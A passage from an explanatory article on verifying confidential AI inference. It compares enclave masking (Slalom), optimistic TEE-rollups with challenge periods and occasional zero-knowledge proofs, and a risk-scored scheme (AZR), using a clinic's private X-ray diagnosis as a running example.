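The masks work because the enclave knows the weights in advance. In training, the weights change at every step, so the enclave would have to recalculate the masked products each time. Attention in a language model multiplies two matrices that both depend on the input, so the enclave can't prepare those products beforehand.

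With Slalom, the stranger who sells diagnoses could use a home GPU without a confidential mode. But the enclave would still be in his machine, and if he broke its security, he could read the clinic's X-ray and approve false results.

### Attestation with challenges and occasional proofs

*Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design meant to limit the damage from a broken TEE. The customer gets an attested answer from a TEE within about half a second and can use it provisionally. Other participants then have a period in which to repeat the computation and challenge the result. The dispute process narrows the disagreement to one layer of the model and then to one matrix product, much as in Verde. The network also requires a zero-knowledge proof at random, about 1% of the time.

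If an operator stole an attestation key and signed a false answer, an honest challenger could still show that the answer was false. The guarantee of a correct final result then depends on both the hardware and one honest, active challenger.

Chan and colleagues' headline results come from a simulation: 99% of the throughput of a centralised service, an average delay of 0.8 seconds and a cost of 7 cents per query. If one query in a hundred needs a proof, the delay and cost are inconsistent with their other estimates. They estimate that a proof takes over 1,200 seconds, which would add over 12 seconds to the average delay, and that checking it on a blockchain costs $45, which would add 45 cents to the average cost per query.

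The figures make more sense if the network picks one batch of queries in a hundred and demands a proof for a single query in that batch, as the paper's algorithm does. But if each batch holds 100 queries, a false answer has only a one in 10,000 chance of being checked. Faster proof systems have since made more frequent checks practical.

A more basic problem with the challenges is that a challenger has to know the query to repeat the computation, but the customer encrypts it so that only the TEE can read it. If the clinic keeps its X-ray private, nobody else can challenge the diagnosis, and the clinic can't do so itself without a copy of the model. Publishing the X-ray would give up the confidentiality the clinic wanted from the TEE. A stolen key would also expose the X-ray immediately, and a successful challenge could not undo that.

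Virani (2026), in *AZR*, proposes choosing the check to suit each request. The system calculates a risk score from the money at stake, the opportunities for attack and the sensitivity of the data, then uses it to choose between attestation, a challenge period and, for the riskiest requests, a zero-knowledge proof. Virani estimates that, for a small language model, this would cut blockchain fees by 61% compared with proving every answer. Several of the paper's figures are projections from earlier benchmarks, and Virani leaves a complete prototype to future work.
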